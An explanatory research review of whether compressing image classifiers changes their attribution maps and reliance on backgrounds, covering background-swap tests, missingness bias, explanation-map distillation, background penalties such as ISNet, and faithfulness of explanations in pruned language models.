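The Only-BG-T images supply the backgrounds for the three mixed versions. Xiao and colleagues chose this simple tiling over an inpainting network, which generates new content to fill a gap, because such a network might have learned that flowers usually have insects on them and filled the gap with an insect.

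The difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, called the BG-gap, measures the effect of the background's class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the damage from that largely cancels out. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its BG-gap is therefore 6 points. Comparing the originals directly with Mixed-Rand would give 20 points, because accuracy falls by 14 points even when the new background comes from the right class. A small MobileNetV3 scored 91.0%, 69.7% and 56.1%, so it lost more than the ResNet-50 at both steps.

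The same correction could change the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose that with new backgrounds from the same class, the compressed model scores 82% and the control 85%. Pasting then lowers accuracy by 7 points for the compressed model and 5 for the control, and the BG-gaps are 8 and 6 points. Of the 4 extra points the compressed model loses, only 2 come from the background's class. The other 2 come from pasting itself, which suggests that compression made the network more fragile to image edits.

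ImageNet-9 also provides a way to check that the test works. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on the original photographs and another on Mixed-Rand, where the background gives no clue to the label. The network trained on the originals scored 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, while the one trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.3% and 71.5%. A new background test should reproduce this contrast before anyone uses it to compare networks that may differ by only a few points.

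### How different should the new background be?

The size of the effect depends on how unusual the new background is for the object. Bersch and colleagues built a dataset called ImageNet-OOC1k to measure this. They used existing object outlines to remove objects from ImageNet photographs with an inpainting tool, then checked the results by eye, which reduces the risk that worried Xiao and colleagues. They pasted other objects onto the empty scenes and ranked how badly each object's class matched the scene's original class by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use to recognize the two classes.

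All 35 networks were less accurate on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones, by 9 to 19 points. Accuracy mostly fell on natural scenes as the mismatch grew, but it rose on some scenes, more often those with streets, rooms or other human surroundings.

The compressed model and the control should get exactly the same composites, because different random backgrounds could cause some of the difference between their results. The backgrounds should cover several levels of mismatch, since a result that appears only with the strangest combinations would be weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

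Bersch and colleagues also checked whether pasting could explain the decline. In a sample of 30,000 composites, accounting for differences in brightness and colour across the object's edge barely changed the estimated effect of mismatch. This suggests that the edges were about equally bad at every level of mismatch, but it doesn't show that they were harmless, so the same-class comparison is still necessary.

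### Plain colours, blur and noise

Filling the background with a plain colour avoids choosing a new scene, but the network may respond to the fill itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small square patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", an effect they call missingness bias. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original one. Results were similar when the patches were filled with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel.

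If a compressed model is more prone to this bias than the control, its score will drop further when someone fills in the background, even if it never used the background. The bias can also hide real differences. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the network's answer changed. When they blacked out patches on the ResNet-50, the network's own LIME map did no better than a random ranking. Vision transformers can process an image with patches left out entirely. When patches were removed this way, the transformer's own map clearly did best, followed by the map of an identical transformer trained with a different seed. Black patches might therefore also hide a difference between a full and a compressed network.

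The bias may be smaller when the removed area is a whole background. Bersch and colleagues put cut-out objects on black, white and noisy backgrounds. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, but it varied little between the three backgrounds. A single object on black doesn't resemble a crossword the way scattered black squares do. Jain and colleagues also found less bias with very large patches. But none of these networks was a compressed version of another, so accuracy might vary more between fills after pruning or quantization.

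Each fill has its own weakness:

- Blur caused less bias in Jain and colleagues' experiments, but they could still roughly recognize many photographs that they had blurred completely, so blur underestimates how much a network depends on the background.
- Noise can match some properties of a photograph. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, fill masked regions with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image. Their classifier learns from noise-masked images during training, whereas an ordinary compressed model would find them unfamiliar. The noise Bersch and colleagues used has larger, smoother blotches, which is closer to the structure of a real photograph.
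- Leaving patches out works only for transformers. Jain and colleagues dropped every patch that touched the region they were removing, which in a background test would trim the edge of the object. Keeping those patches leaves a thin band of background instead.

Swapped natural backgrounds are the best choice for the main result because every part of the image is photographic, and swapping in a background from the same class controls for the effect of pasting. Plain and noisy fills are a useful check. If the compressed model's performance drops more than the control's with every fill, the result is unlikely to depend on one kind of strange image.

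### Correcting for missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use a measure from earlier work that could show whether two networks differ in this bias. If $p_c$ is the share of intact images that a network assigns to class $c$, and $p_c'$ is the share after masking, the bias is

$$\sum_c p_c' \ln\frac{p_c'}{p_c}.$$

Suppose a network labels half of a set of brain scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 80% "healthy" after parts of the scans are blacked out. The bias is $0.8\ln 1.6 + 0.2\ln 0.4$, or about 0.19. It is zero whenever the shares stay the same, so it doesn't capture errors that cancel, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction.

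Some remedies would remove the effect this test is meant to measure. Retraining on masked images, as in ROAR, produces a different network, and if the masks remove the backgrounds, it also trains that network to work without them.

Sridhar and colleagues offer a correction that needs less computation and leaves the network unchanged. It replaces the network's class scores $z$ for a masked image with $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer matches the network's answer for the intact image. In a background test, this correction could remove a real effect. If a network usually stops recognizing cows when the grass disappears, a correction fitted to such images would raise the score for "cow" again, and $B$ would shrink. Fitting the correction on randomly placed masks reduces this risk, but researchers should still report the uncorrected result.

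### Confidence and outlines

As with deletion and insertion, a change in confidence alone can affect the result, raising or lowering $B$ depending on which score is used. With two classes, suppose the true class leads by 4 in the full model and new backgrounds reduce the lead to 2. The probability of the true class falls from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of 0.10. If compression halves every raw score, every image keeps the same label, but the lead now falls from 2 to 1 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.73, a drop of 0.15. The background effect has grown by half when measured by probability but halved when measured by lead.

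Rescaling each network's raw scores by a single number can correct this. The number is chosen on separate, unaltered photographs so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. If the full and compressed models are equally accurate and differ only in scale, rescaling makes their values of $B$ equal again. $B$ can then be the drop in the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The share of predicted labels that change is a useful second measure because rescaling never affects it.

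Outlines cause trouble mainly in tests that remove the object, where even a black rectangle reveals the object's size. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black, so it had no useful backgrounds to learn from, yet it scored about 23% on images with the objects removed, compared with 11% for guessing. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that megaliths, obelisks and sunglasses may also stay nearly recognizable when covered with a flat colour, because their natural colour is close to the mask's. When an object has both a distinctive shape and a colour like the mask's, the paper recommends layer masking, which suppresses the masked region inside the network. It also found a network whose training had made it more robust to grey fill than to layer masking, so no single method suits every network.

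Replacing the background avoids most of this, because the outlined object is still there. But a flat fill can make the outline unusually crisp, which is another reason to prefer natural scenes.

### When the background is real evidence

A larger $B$ isn't necessarily a fault, because grass makes "cow" more likely in ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify about 35% of the test photographs correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because they inferred it from photographs that the network got right originally but wrong on Mixed-Rand. The network's accuracy also fell by 12 points on Mixed-Same, so some of those errors must come from pasting or the loss of matching surroundings.

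The wrong answers help to separate these causes. If the network predicts "fish" for a dog pasted onto an underwater scene, the background caused the error. If it predicts "instrument", the cause is probably just that the image is a composite. A compressed model that predicts the background's class more often than the control does is relying on the background in a way that could cause real errors. A network that only becomes less certain without its usual context is a milder concern. Researchers can also plant a region that is certain to be irrelevant, as Chormai and colleagues did with digits and Iofinova and colleagues did with a yellow square, but the result then applies only to that kind of shortcut.

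A small $B$ can also mislead, because the object alone may be enough for the right answer even if the network also uses the background. Suppose a network's score for "cow" is the larger of two numbers, one computed from the cow and one from the grass, and both are 1 in a photograph. Replacing the grass leaves the score at 1, so $B$ is zero, but the network would also answer "cow" for an empty field. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, handle such redundant evidence by keeping one part of the image and blurring everything else. The equivalent test here is to remove the object and see whether the network still names it. The tiled images of Only-BG-T are preferable for this because they leave no silhouette.

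### Separating fragility from reliance on the background

Reviewer 2 asked about both robustness and sensitivity to the wrong areas, so the test should also disturb the object. If compression makes the network more sensitive to noise in the object and in the background by similar amounts, the network has become less robust in general. Relative foreground sensitivity, a measure from Moayeri and colleagues, can be used to compare the two effects. They also define a version for single images that uses the probability of the true class.

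Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025) show in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* that a masking test can mislead without a comparison to masking irrelevant regions. They covered relevant regions of images and asked questions of four models that process both pictures and text. GPT-4o's final answer changed in 75% of cases, but it also changed in 58% when they covered randomly chosen irrelevant regions instead. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the figures were 59% and 27%. They counted an answer as changed if its text similarity to the original answer fell below a threshold, so some of the changed answers may differ only in wording. Even so, a large part of the effect didn't depend on covering the relevant region.

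### Does drift predict the change?

A simple correlation between $D$ and the rise in $B$ is not enough for the second comparison, because difficult photographs may have unstable maps and fragile answers for unrelated reasons. In another invented example, new backgrounds reduce the compressed model's accuracy by 1 point more than the full model's in the third of photographs whose maps moved least, and by 9 points more in the third whose maps moved most. If those figures become 4 and 6 points among photographs on which the full model was equally confident, most of the original pattern came from difficulty.

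The analysis could follow Bersch and colleagues, who estimated how accuracy changes with mismatch while giving every background and every cut-out object its own baseline. Adding the object baselines reduced the median decline from 0.98 to 0.61 points per hundred steps in the ranking, so differences between objects had accounted for over a third of the original decline. Accuracy still declined with mismatch in all 35 networks.

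The same method can't be applied directly to drift if there is only one compressed model. Each photograph then has a single value of $D$, and a separate baseline for each photograph would absorb it completely. Compressing the network to several levels, such as 50%, 70% and 90% pruning, solves this. For photograph $x$ at level $\ell$, the analysis would fit

$$B_\ell(x) = a_x + b_\ell + \beta D_\ell(x) + \text{error},$$

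where $a_x$ is the photograph's own baseline and $b_\ell$ is the average effect of that level of compression. A positive $\beta$ means that a photograph's background effect grows more at the levels where its map moves more than expected. Its interval should allow for photographs that share a background and, as before, for different training runs. Running the same analysis on the controls, with one for each amount of extra training, would show whether the link is specific to compression.

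The analysis should also use the change in the share of the map that lies outside the outline, because $D$ is the same size whether a map moves from the cow to the grass or from the grass to the cow. It should also report how well drift predicts the result for individual photographs. With enough photographs, a correlation of 0.2 would be statistically significant but explain only 4% of the variation, so a moved map would be a poor warning about any particular photograph.

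Xiao and colleagues' results hint that maps and background dependence can change together. Their network trained on Mixed-Rand had almost no BG-gap, and its maps appeared to mark more of the object than the ordinary network's did. But they show this for only two photographs, and the training had made the background completely useless as a cue, which is a much stronger change than compression is likely to cause.

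### What each result would mean

Before running the test, researchers should choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 2 points of accuracy. If the whole interval lies below that value, they can conclude that compression has no important effect. In the worked example, the interval of 1 to 7 points would show that the compressed model loses more accuracy than the control, but not that the difference is large enough to matter.

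| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Background effect higher than in the control, and the rise is larger where maps moved more | Compression made the network more sensitive to the background, and a moved map helps to find the affected photographs. |
| Background effect higher than in the control, but unrelated to drift | Compression made the network more sensitive to the background, but moved maps don't show where. |
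| Average background effect no higher than in the control, but related to drift | Sensitivity rose in some photographs and fell in others, and maps give some indication of which. |
| Background effect no higher than in the control and unrelated to drift | For this network and compression method, a moved map isn't a sign of greater sensitivity to the background. |
| Similar extra losses with same-class backgrounds, or with noise on the object | The network became less robust in general, without a particular shift towards the background. |
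| Drift predicts the background effect equally well in the control | Moved maps are informative, but the link comes from retraining and not from compression. |
| Interval includes both zero and the smallest difference that matters | The test is undecided and needs more photographs or training runs. |

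## Does keeping the original map make a compressed model more robust?

If a shifted map makes a compressed model fragile, training the model to keep the original map should make it less fragile. Park and colleagues developed a way to keep the map, but tested the resulting networks only on unaltered photographs. Other researchers trained networks to match or avoid particular maps, then tested them on altered images. Robustness usually improved, but the gain depended heavily on the kind of map. Grad-CAM, which Park and colleagues used, was often one of the weaker choices.

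### How map matching works

The method adds a second goal to fine-tuning or distillation. Each training photograph goes through four steps:

1. Run the full and compressed networks on the photograph and take the activations $A_c$ of each channel $c$ in the last convolutional layer.
2. Give each channel a weight $U_c$ and add the channels together, which produces one map per network even if the networks have different numbers of channels.
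3. Divide each map by its length, the square root of its summed squared values, so that only the pattern matters.
4. Add the distance between the two maps to the ordinary training loss $L$.

With $t$ for the full network and $s$ for the compressed one, the map and the total loss are

$$M = V\Big(\sum_c U_c\,T(A_c)\Big), \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L + \beta\,\left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s\rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t\rVert}\right\rVert.$$

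$T$ and $V$ are optional functions applied before and after the sum, and $\beta$ sets the weight given to the map. Suppose the full network's map has the values 3 and 4 in two cells, and the compressed network's has 4 and 3. Both maps have length 5, so dividing by length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the compressed network's map were 30 and 40, the distance would be zero, because dividing by its length also gives (0.6, 0.8).

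Park and colleagues tried three ways of weighting the channels:

- Equal weights: the map adds up the squared activations of all channels. Zagoruyko and Komodakis had introduced this version in 2017 to make students more accurate. It shows where the layer is active, but not which class the activity supports.
- Gradient-based weights: this is the Grad-CAM map for the full network's top class.
- Randomly dropped channels: the map is the same, but training leaves out a random selection of channels. Park and colleagues hoped this would stop the student from imitating the map only superficially.

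Zagoruyko and Komodakis had also tried a gradient-based version, but they used gradients of the training loss. In the NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 1 thought the class score was a better choice. When a network is already confident and correct, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so matching loss gradients would concentrate on the photographs it gets most wrong.

### What matching changed

The table shows the results for the smallest student, which had an eighth of the full network's channels.

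| Training | Mean average precision | F1 | AUC | Point accuracy | Cosine with the full model's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 76.91 | 52.51 | 78.74 | 67.26 | 0.563 |
| With equal weights | 79.56 | 58.91 | 81.99 | 78.49 | 0.652 |
| With gradient-based weights | 80.14 | 60.70 | 87.88 | 79.59 | 0.813 |
| With randomly dropped channels | 80.86 | 61.43 | 88.06 | 79.12 | 0.842 |
| Full model | 91.83 | 78.44 | 88.79 | 80.21 | – |

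The best variant closed 93% of the gap in AUC between the plain student and the full model. The rise in cosine similarity is less surprising, because the added loss falls exactly when the cosine rises. The reported cosine of 0.842 may also be too high. In every other row of the distillation results, the published distance between maps is 100 to 102 times one minus the cosine. This student's distance is 19.49, which implies a cosine of about 0.81, the same as without random dropping.

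The students' mean average precision rose by 4 points and their F1 by 9. A robustness test on them would have been hard to interpret, because a student that has learned the task better might also cope better with altered images, whatever its explanation map looks like. Mean average precision also rose after structured pruning, from 83.76 to 89.07.

In some of the other results, networks with nearly the same accuracy had maps of different quality. Among the half-width students, equal weights and randomly dropped channels gave almost the same mean average precision (86.48 and 86.42), but their AUCs were 85.05 and 88.89. On ImageNet with 90% of the weights removed, matching raised AUC from 75.43 to 80.63, while accuracy rose only from 70.38% to 70.46%. Running either pair of networks on images with swapped backgrounds would test whether the one with the better map is also more robust.

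The accuracy gain on Pascal VOC probably came from the small training set. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with and without training the student to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps. Matching raised accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% with 50 training images per class, but made no difference with the full training set, where accuracy was 71.8% either way. A map gives the student extra information about each image, which helps most when there are few images.

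### Copying the map without copying the decision

Reviewer 1 thought a student model was unlikely to copy its teacher's explanation map without also adopting the teacher's decision process, but later work found that training can produce such a student.

Grad-CAM assumes that each cell in a late layer mainly carries information from the part of the image at the same position. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, point out that this usually holds after ordinary training, but that networks can easily learn to violate it when training optimizes the map. They call this spurious mapping. Suppose a late layer has one cell at the position of a cow and another at the position of the grass. The cow activates the first cell in the teacher, but in the student that cell is activated by information about the grass, which earlier layers have carried into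 it. Both Grad-CAM maps mark the cow, so the matching loss is zero, even though replacing the grass would switch off the student's cell.

Two other features of the method allow superficial copying. Grad-CAM maps leave out evidence against a class, so a student could start to treat a beach as evidence against "cow" without changing its map. Park and colleagues matched the map only for the full network's top class, so the background could gain influence over the scores of other classes.

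Reviewer 1 raised the paper's score after the researchers' response, saying it had addressed both main concerns. The published supplement includes a remove-and-retrain (ROAR) check on the quarter-width student's maps. Removing the pixels the maps ranked as most important lowered the retrained classifier's F1 more than removing random pixels did, and the drop was about the same with the matched student's maps as with the full network's. Park and colleagues concluded that matching had preserved the attributions.

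ROAR can't rule out superficial copying because it never tests the student itself. A student that copied the full network's maps perfectly would get the same ROAR score as the full network, even if its answers depended entirely on the grass. Altering the lowest-ranked pixels, as Reviewer 1 suggested, would detect this.

Maps that the training didn't target are better evidence. In the smallest student, matching Grad-CAM maps closed half of the AUC gap in LRP maps and about three quarters of the gap in Excitation Backprop and RAP maps. LRP's point accuracy rose from 53.43 to 64.08, close to the full network's 65.48. LRP traces relevance back to the pixels, so a student that used the grass despite its matched Grad-CAM map would be less likely to improve this much. But the student had also become more accurate, which could have improved all of its maps.

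### Matched maps and changed backgrounds

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested directly whether map matching makes students less dependent on the background. They used a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, then tested the networks on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The teacher was a ResNet-50 already trained to focus on the bird. Some students learned to match only the teacher's outputs, while others also learned to match its Grad-CAM maps. The table shows accuracy on the reversed photographs and how often student and teacher gave the same answer, both in percent.

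| Student | Accuracy, outputs only | Accuracy, outputs and maps | Agreement, outputs only | Agreement, outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 | 55.5 | 64.4 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 | 57.0 | 68.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 | 57.1 | 68.6 |

Matching the maps raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points in all four students. This is good evidence that matching can reduce dependence on the background, although none of the students became robust. Guessing would score 50%, and a network that used only the background would score 0%. Even the best student scored below 50%, so it followed the background more often than the bird.

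The teacher itself classified only 61.2% of the reversed photographs correctly. The agreement figures show how much of its resistance the students picked up. If all the figures come from the same photographs, the MobileNet student trained to match only the teacher's outputs was right on about 33% of the photographs the teacher got right, and the one trained to match its maps as well was right on about 53%.

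These gains may be larger than an engineer would see in practice. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose checkpoints using validation photographs that included reversed backgrounds, which an engineer might not have. Map matching also had an extra setting to tune. Longer training and blending pairs of training images also improved agreement with the teacher, so map matching isn't the only way to get a more faithful student.

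### Which map to match

Bassi and colleagues compared several kinds of map on COCO-on-Places, a dataset of objects pasted into scenes. In the training images, each class always appeared in its own kind of scene. The teacher received every image with its background replaced by noise, so it couldn't learn to use the scene, while the student received the original images. The table gives accuracy in percent on familiar pairings of object and scene, new scenes, and familiar scenes with the wrong objects.

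| What the student learned from | Familiar pairings | New scenes | Wrong scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 20.6 | 9.8 |
| Teacher's outputs | 84.7 | 60.7 | 52.4 |
| Equally weighted activation maps | 83.1 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Grad-CAM maps | 66.7 | 29.6 | 23.8 |
| LRP maps | 73.6 | 71.0 | 69.2 |
| Teacher, noise backgrounds | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Students that matched LRP maps were almost unaffected by the scene. Those that matched Grad-CAM maps did much worse than students trained only on the teacher's outputs. In Park and colleagues' experiments, matching Grad-CAM maps had given better localization than matching equally weighted maps. Here, equally weighted maps computed with the same formula made students far more robust than Grad-CAM maps did. How well a map localizes the object is therefore a poor guide to which matching method best protects a network.

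The result doesn't contradict the Waterbirds gains, because the Waterbirds students matched outputs as well as Grad-CAM maps, while Bassi and colleagues trained their student models on maps alone and copied the final layer from the teacher. Their teacher and students also had the same architecture, DenseNet121, so their experiment involved no compression.

Another of their experiments did use a smaller student. They distilled CLIP, a model trained on images and text, into a ResNet-18 that had to tell two dog breeds apart. In training, every Tibetan Mastiff wore a red necktie and every Pekingese a purple bow tie. With the ties swapped, the student scored 62.4% when trained on labels, 66.3% with Grad-CAM maps, 75.2% with outputs (plain distillation), 77.2% with LRP maps and 78.2% with equally weighted maps. All the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 101 photographs. If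 it was that size, the student trained with LRP maps classified only two more photographs correctly than the one trained with plain distillation.

### Penalizing attribution on the background

A network can learn to keep its map off the background instead of copying a teacher. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, computed an LRP map for each training image and penalized relevance outside the object's outline. The resulting network, which they call an ISNet, needs outlines only during training.

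To test it, they added a circle, triangle or square to the background of each training image, with one shape for each class. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for networks that classified three breeds of dog.

| Training | Usual shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Penalty on background Grad-CAM | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| Penalty on background gradients | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
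| Penalty on background LRP (ISNet) | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| Standard, trained without shapes | – | 0.556 | – |

The Grad-CAM penalty hardly helped, which fits the problem of spurious mapping. It worked better on photographs of faces, raising the score with misleading shapes from 0.398 to 0.633, but the score was 0.807 with the LRP penalty. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains the difference by arguing that LRP captures how neurons influence one another from layer to layer, so reducing the background's relevance also restricts its influence on the output.

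The LRP penalty also helped when shortcuts occurred naturally in the data. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the ISNet detected COVID-19 and pneumonia with an F1 of 0.773, compared with 0.546 for a standard DenseNet121. These results show that controlling a map can improve robustness, but they don't show that it repairs damage from compression, because all the networks were full-size.

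### Why a small gradient isn't enough

The gradient penalty in the dog experiment reduced the effect of the shapes but didn't remove it. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. A gradient penalty makes the output flat at the training images, but the output can still change between and beyond them.

Suppose the background is a single number $x_2$ that is either 0 or 1 in every training photograph, and that it adds

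$$\sin^2(\pi x_2)$$

to the score. At both 0 and 1 this term and its slope are zero, so the penalty is satisfied and a gradient map shows no reliance on the background. At $x_2 = 0.5$ the term is 1. Heo and colleagues prove a related result for Gaussian processes, a family of random functions. Even with a slope of zero at every training point, they derive a lower bound on the change in output that grows with the change in the irrelevant input. The bound becomes small only when the functions are very smooth, and forcing a network to be that smooth can also make it less responsive to the object.

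The researchers therefore trained networks on images with altered irrelevant regions, and compared this method with the gradient penalty. One task was to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones, where standard networks had used the nutrient solution behind the leaf. They tested the networks on images with the background filled with a single average colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 54.8% for a standard network and 68.2% with the gradient penalty. It reached 78.5% with training that used a search for the most harmful background changes, and 80.1% with the best combination of the two approaches. A flat fill can give misleading results, but tests with noise in the background agreed with these.

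Altering the background during training also has a limit, because training can't easily find all the harmful changes when the irrelevant region has many pixels. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a decoy in the other. The decoy revealed the label during training but was misleading at test time. Accuracy on the worst digit was 46.2% with the gradient penalty, 47.6% with training that used guaranteed bounds on the effect of changes, and 95.0% with both.

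Gradient size predicted accuracy poorly in these results. The typical gradient on the decoy half was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with the bounds, almost 3,000 times as large, yet the two networks were about equally accurate. Dividing by the gradient on the digit half gives 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the bounds, which reverses the order but still doesn't predict which network does better. Heo and colleagues used full-size networks, but matching a compressed network's gradient map at the training photographs leaves its output just as free to change on other inputs.

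### What the student inherits

Training a student to match its teacher's map can only pass on what the teacher already does. If the teacher recognizes cows by the grass, its map marks the grass, and the matching loss pushes the student towards the grass too. The robust students in these experiments had teachers that the researchers had guided towards the bird, trained on noise backgrounds, or taken from CLIP. The researchers considered CLIP largely free of the shortcut. Park and colleagues used an ordinary classifier as the teacher and did not test whether it relied on the background.

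Students trained to match a teacher's maps inherit the weaknesses of those maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained students on Pascal VOC with a teacher whose maps fell mostly inside the objects' boxes but covered the boxes poorly. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the boxes, the teacher scored 21.3, a student distilled from outputs alone scored 31.6, and a student trained to match the teacher's maps scored 24.8. Matching the maps also raised the share of the student's map inside the boxes from 60.1% to 71.1%, because the teacher was strong on that measure.

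Map matching is therefore best seen as a way to prevent new faults when an engineer compresses an ordinary network. It can't be expected to remove faults the original network already has, and it could even worsen a student that would have relied less on the background than its teacher if trained without map matching.

### Attention transfer and pruning

A vision transformer that keeps its teacher's attention maps can be less robust than one that doesn't. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared a student that used its teacher's exact attention maps with a fine-tuned student whose attention had drifted far from the teacher's. The fine-tuned student was more robust to corrupted images. A third student, trained from scratch, had drifted furthest and was the least robust, so drift didn't consistently predict more or less robustness.

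Much of the difference came from training time. The distilled students' robustness kept improving after their accuracy levelled off, so they were at their least robust when training stopped at that point. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* warns that comparing methods at one fixed training length can even reverse the conclusion. Attention maps differ from Grad-CAM or LRP maps, and corruption affects the whole image, so the result doesn't directly concern the background. It does mean a robustness test of Park and colleagues' students should compare several training lengths.

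Explanation-aware pruning uses attribution scores to decide which parts of a network to remove. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) describes earlier work that used such scores to prune an ensemble, a group of models that predict together, and made it more robust as the data changed over time. That work removed whole models from the ensemble, which is quite different from deleting weights inside a single model.

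## Does the same happen in language models?

Compression can also change a language model's explanations while barely affecting its accuracy. The closest parallel to the image studies is the removal of whole attention layers. The words that explanation methods rank highest stay mostly the same at first, but faithfulness scores rise and fall, partly because the model's confidence changes. Quantization also affects the reasons that language models state in words, but testing those reasons requires different methods.

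### Scoring words instead of pixels

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attribution method gives each token a score. For text, LIME hides words instead of image patches. Kernel SHAP works similarly, but weights the samples so that the scores approximate Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors using a rule from game theory.

Two common measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, correspond to deletion and insertion for images. Let $m(x)$ be the model's confidence in its answer to the text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked words. Then

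$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Suppose a model is 0.90 confident that "a dull film with lovely music" is a negative review, and the explanation ranks "dull" highest. If confidence is 0.30 without "dull" and 0.84 with "dull" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.06. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

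As with deletion and insertion, a change in confidence can alter both scores. If pruning reduced all three confidences in the example by a third, comprehensiveness would fall to 0.40 and sufficiency to 0.04. The explanation would look worse on one measure and better on the other, even though "dull" mattered as much as before relative to the rest of the sentence. If comprehensiveness falls while sufficiency rises, a general loss of confidence is less likely to be the cause, and the ranking has probably become less accurate.

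### Removing attention layers

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) pruned Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3. These models have 32 or 36 attention layers, which let each token draw on information from other tokens. The researchers removed up to 16 of these layers, one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least.

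The researchers tested the models on eight datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage. Three contain texts labeled positive or negative (TweetEval, Rotten Tomatoes and SST-2), with a neutral option in TweetEval. RTE contains pairs of sentences labeled by whether one follows from the other. For 200 texts from each dataset, they computed LIME and Kernel SHAP scores and averaged comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

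Removing up to eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 points. The top-ranked words also changed little at first. On ARC Easy, the overlap between Mistral's top LIME words before and after removing one layer stayed close to 1, so LIME's random sampling can't have caused much disagreement there. The overlap tended to shrink as the researchers removed more layers, though not in every case. They counted this trend in 68 of 80 combinations of model, dataset and map method when grouping by model, but their counts by type of task add up to 62.

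The faithfulness scores behaved very differently from one dataset to another. The table shows the LIME results for two cases.

| Attention layers removed | Qwen-3 8B, ARC Challenge: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Mistral 7B, SST-2: accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.558 | 0.273 | 0.122 | 0.689 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.273 | 0.110 | 0.790 | 0.049 | 0.029 |
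| 4 | 0.530 | 0.268 | 0.098 | 0.769 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.497 | 0.227 | 0.088 | 0.753 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 12 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.142 | 0.573 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
| 16 | 0.373 | 0.183 | 0.145 | 0.517 | 0.095 | 0.005 |

Tropeano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally makes explanations less faithful. They suggest that falling confidence may be part of the cause, and that the removed layers may have carried information that matters for explanations even though each changed its input only slightly.

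The Qwen results fit both suggestions at different stages. Up to eight layers, comprehensiveness and sufficiency fall together, as they would if the model had simply become less confident. At 12 layers, comprehensiveness keeps falling but sufficiency rises above its original value, which suggests that the top-ranked words had become a poorer guide to the answer. By then accuracy had dropped by 14 points, so an accuracy check would already have revealed a problem.

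On SST-2, the comprehensiveness of Mistral's explanations more than halved as the model's accuracy rose by 10 points, and it peaked after accuracy had fallen well below the original level. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to explanation quality in both cases. But sufficiency rose and fell along with comprehensiveness, so much of the change in these scores probably came from how strongly the model's confidence reacted to missing words, rather than from how well the explanations ranked the words.

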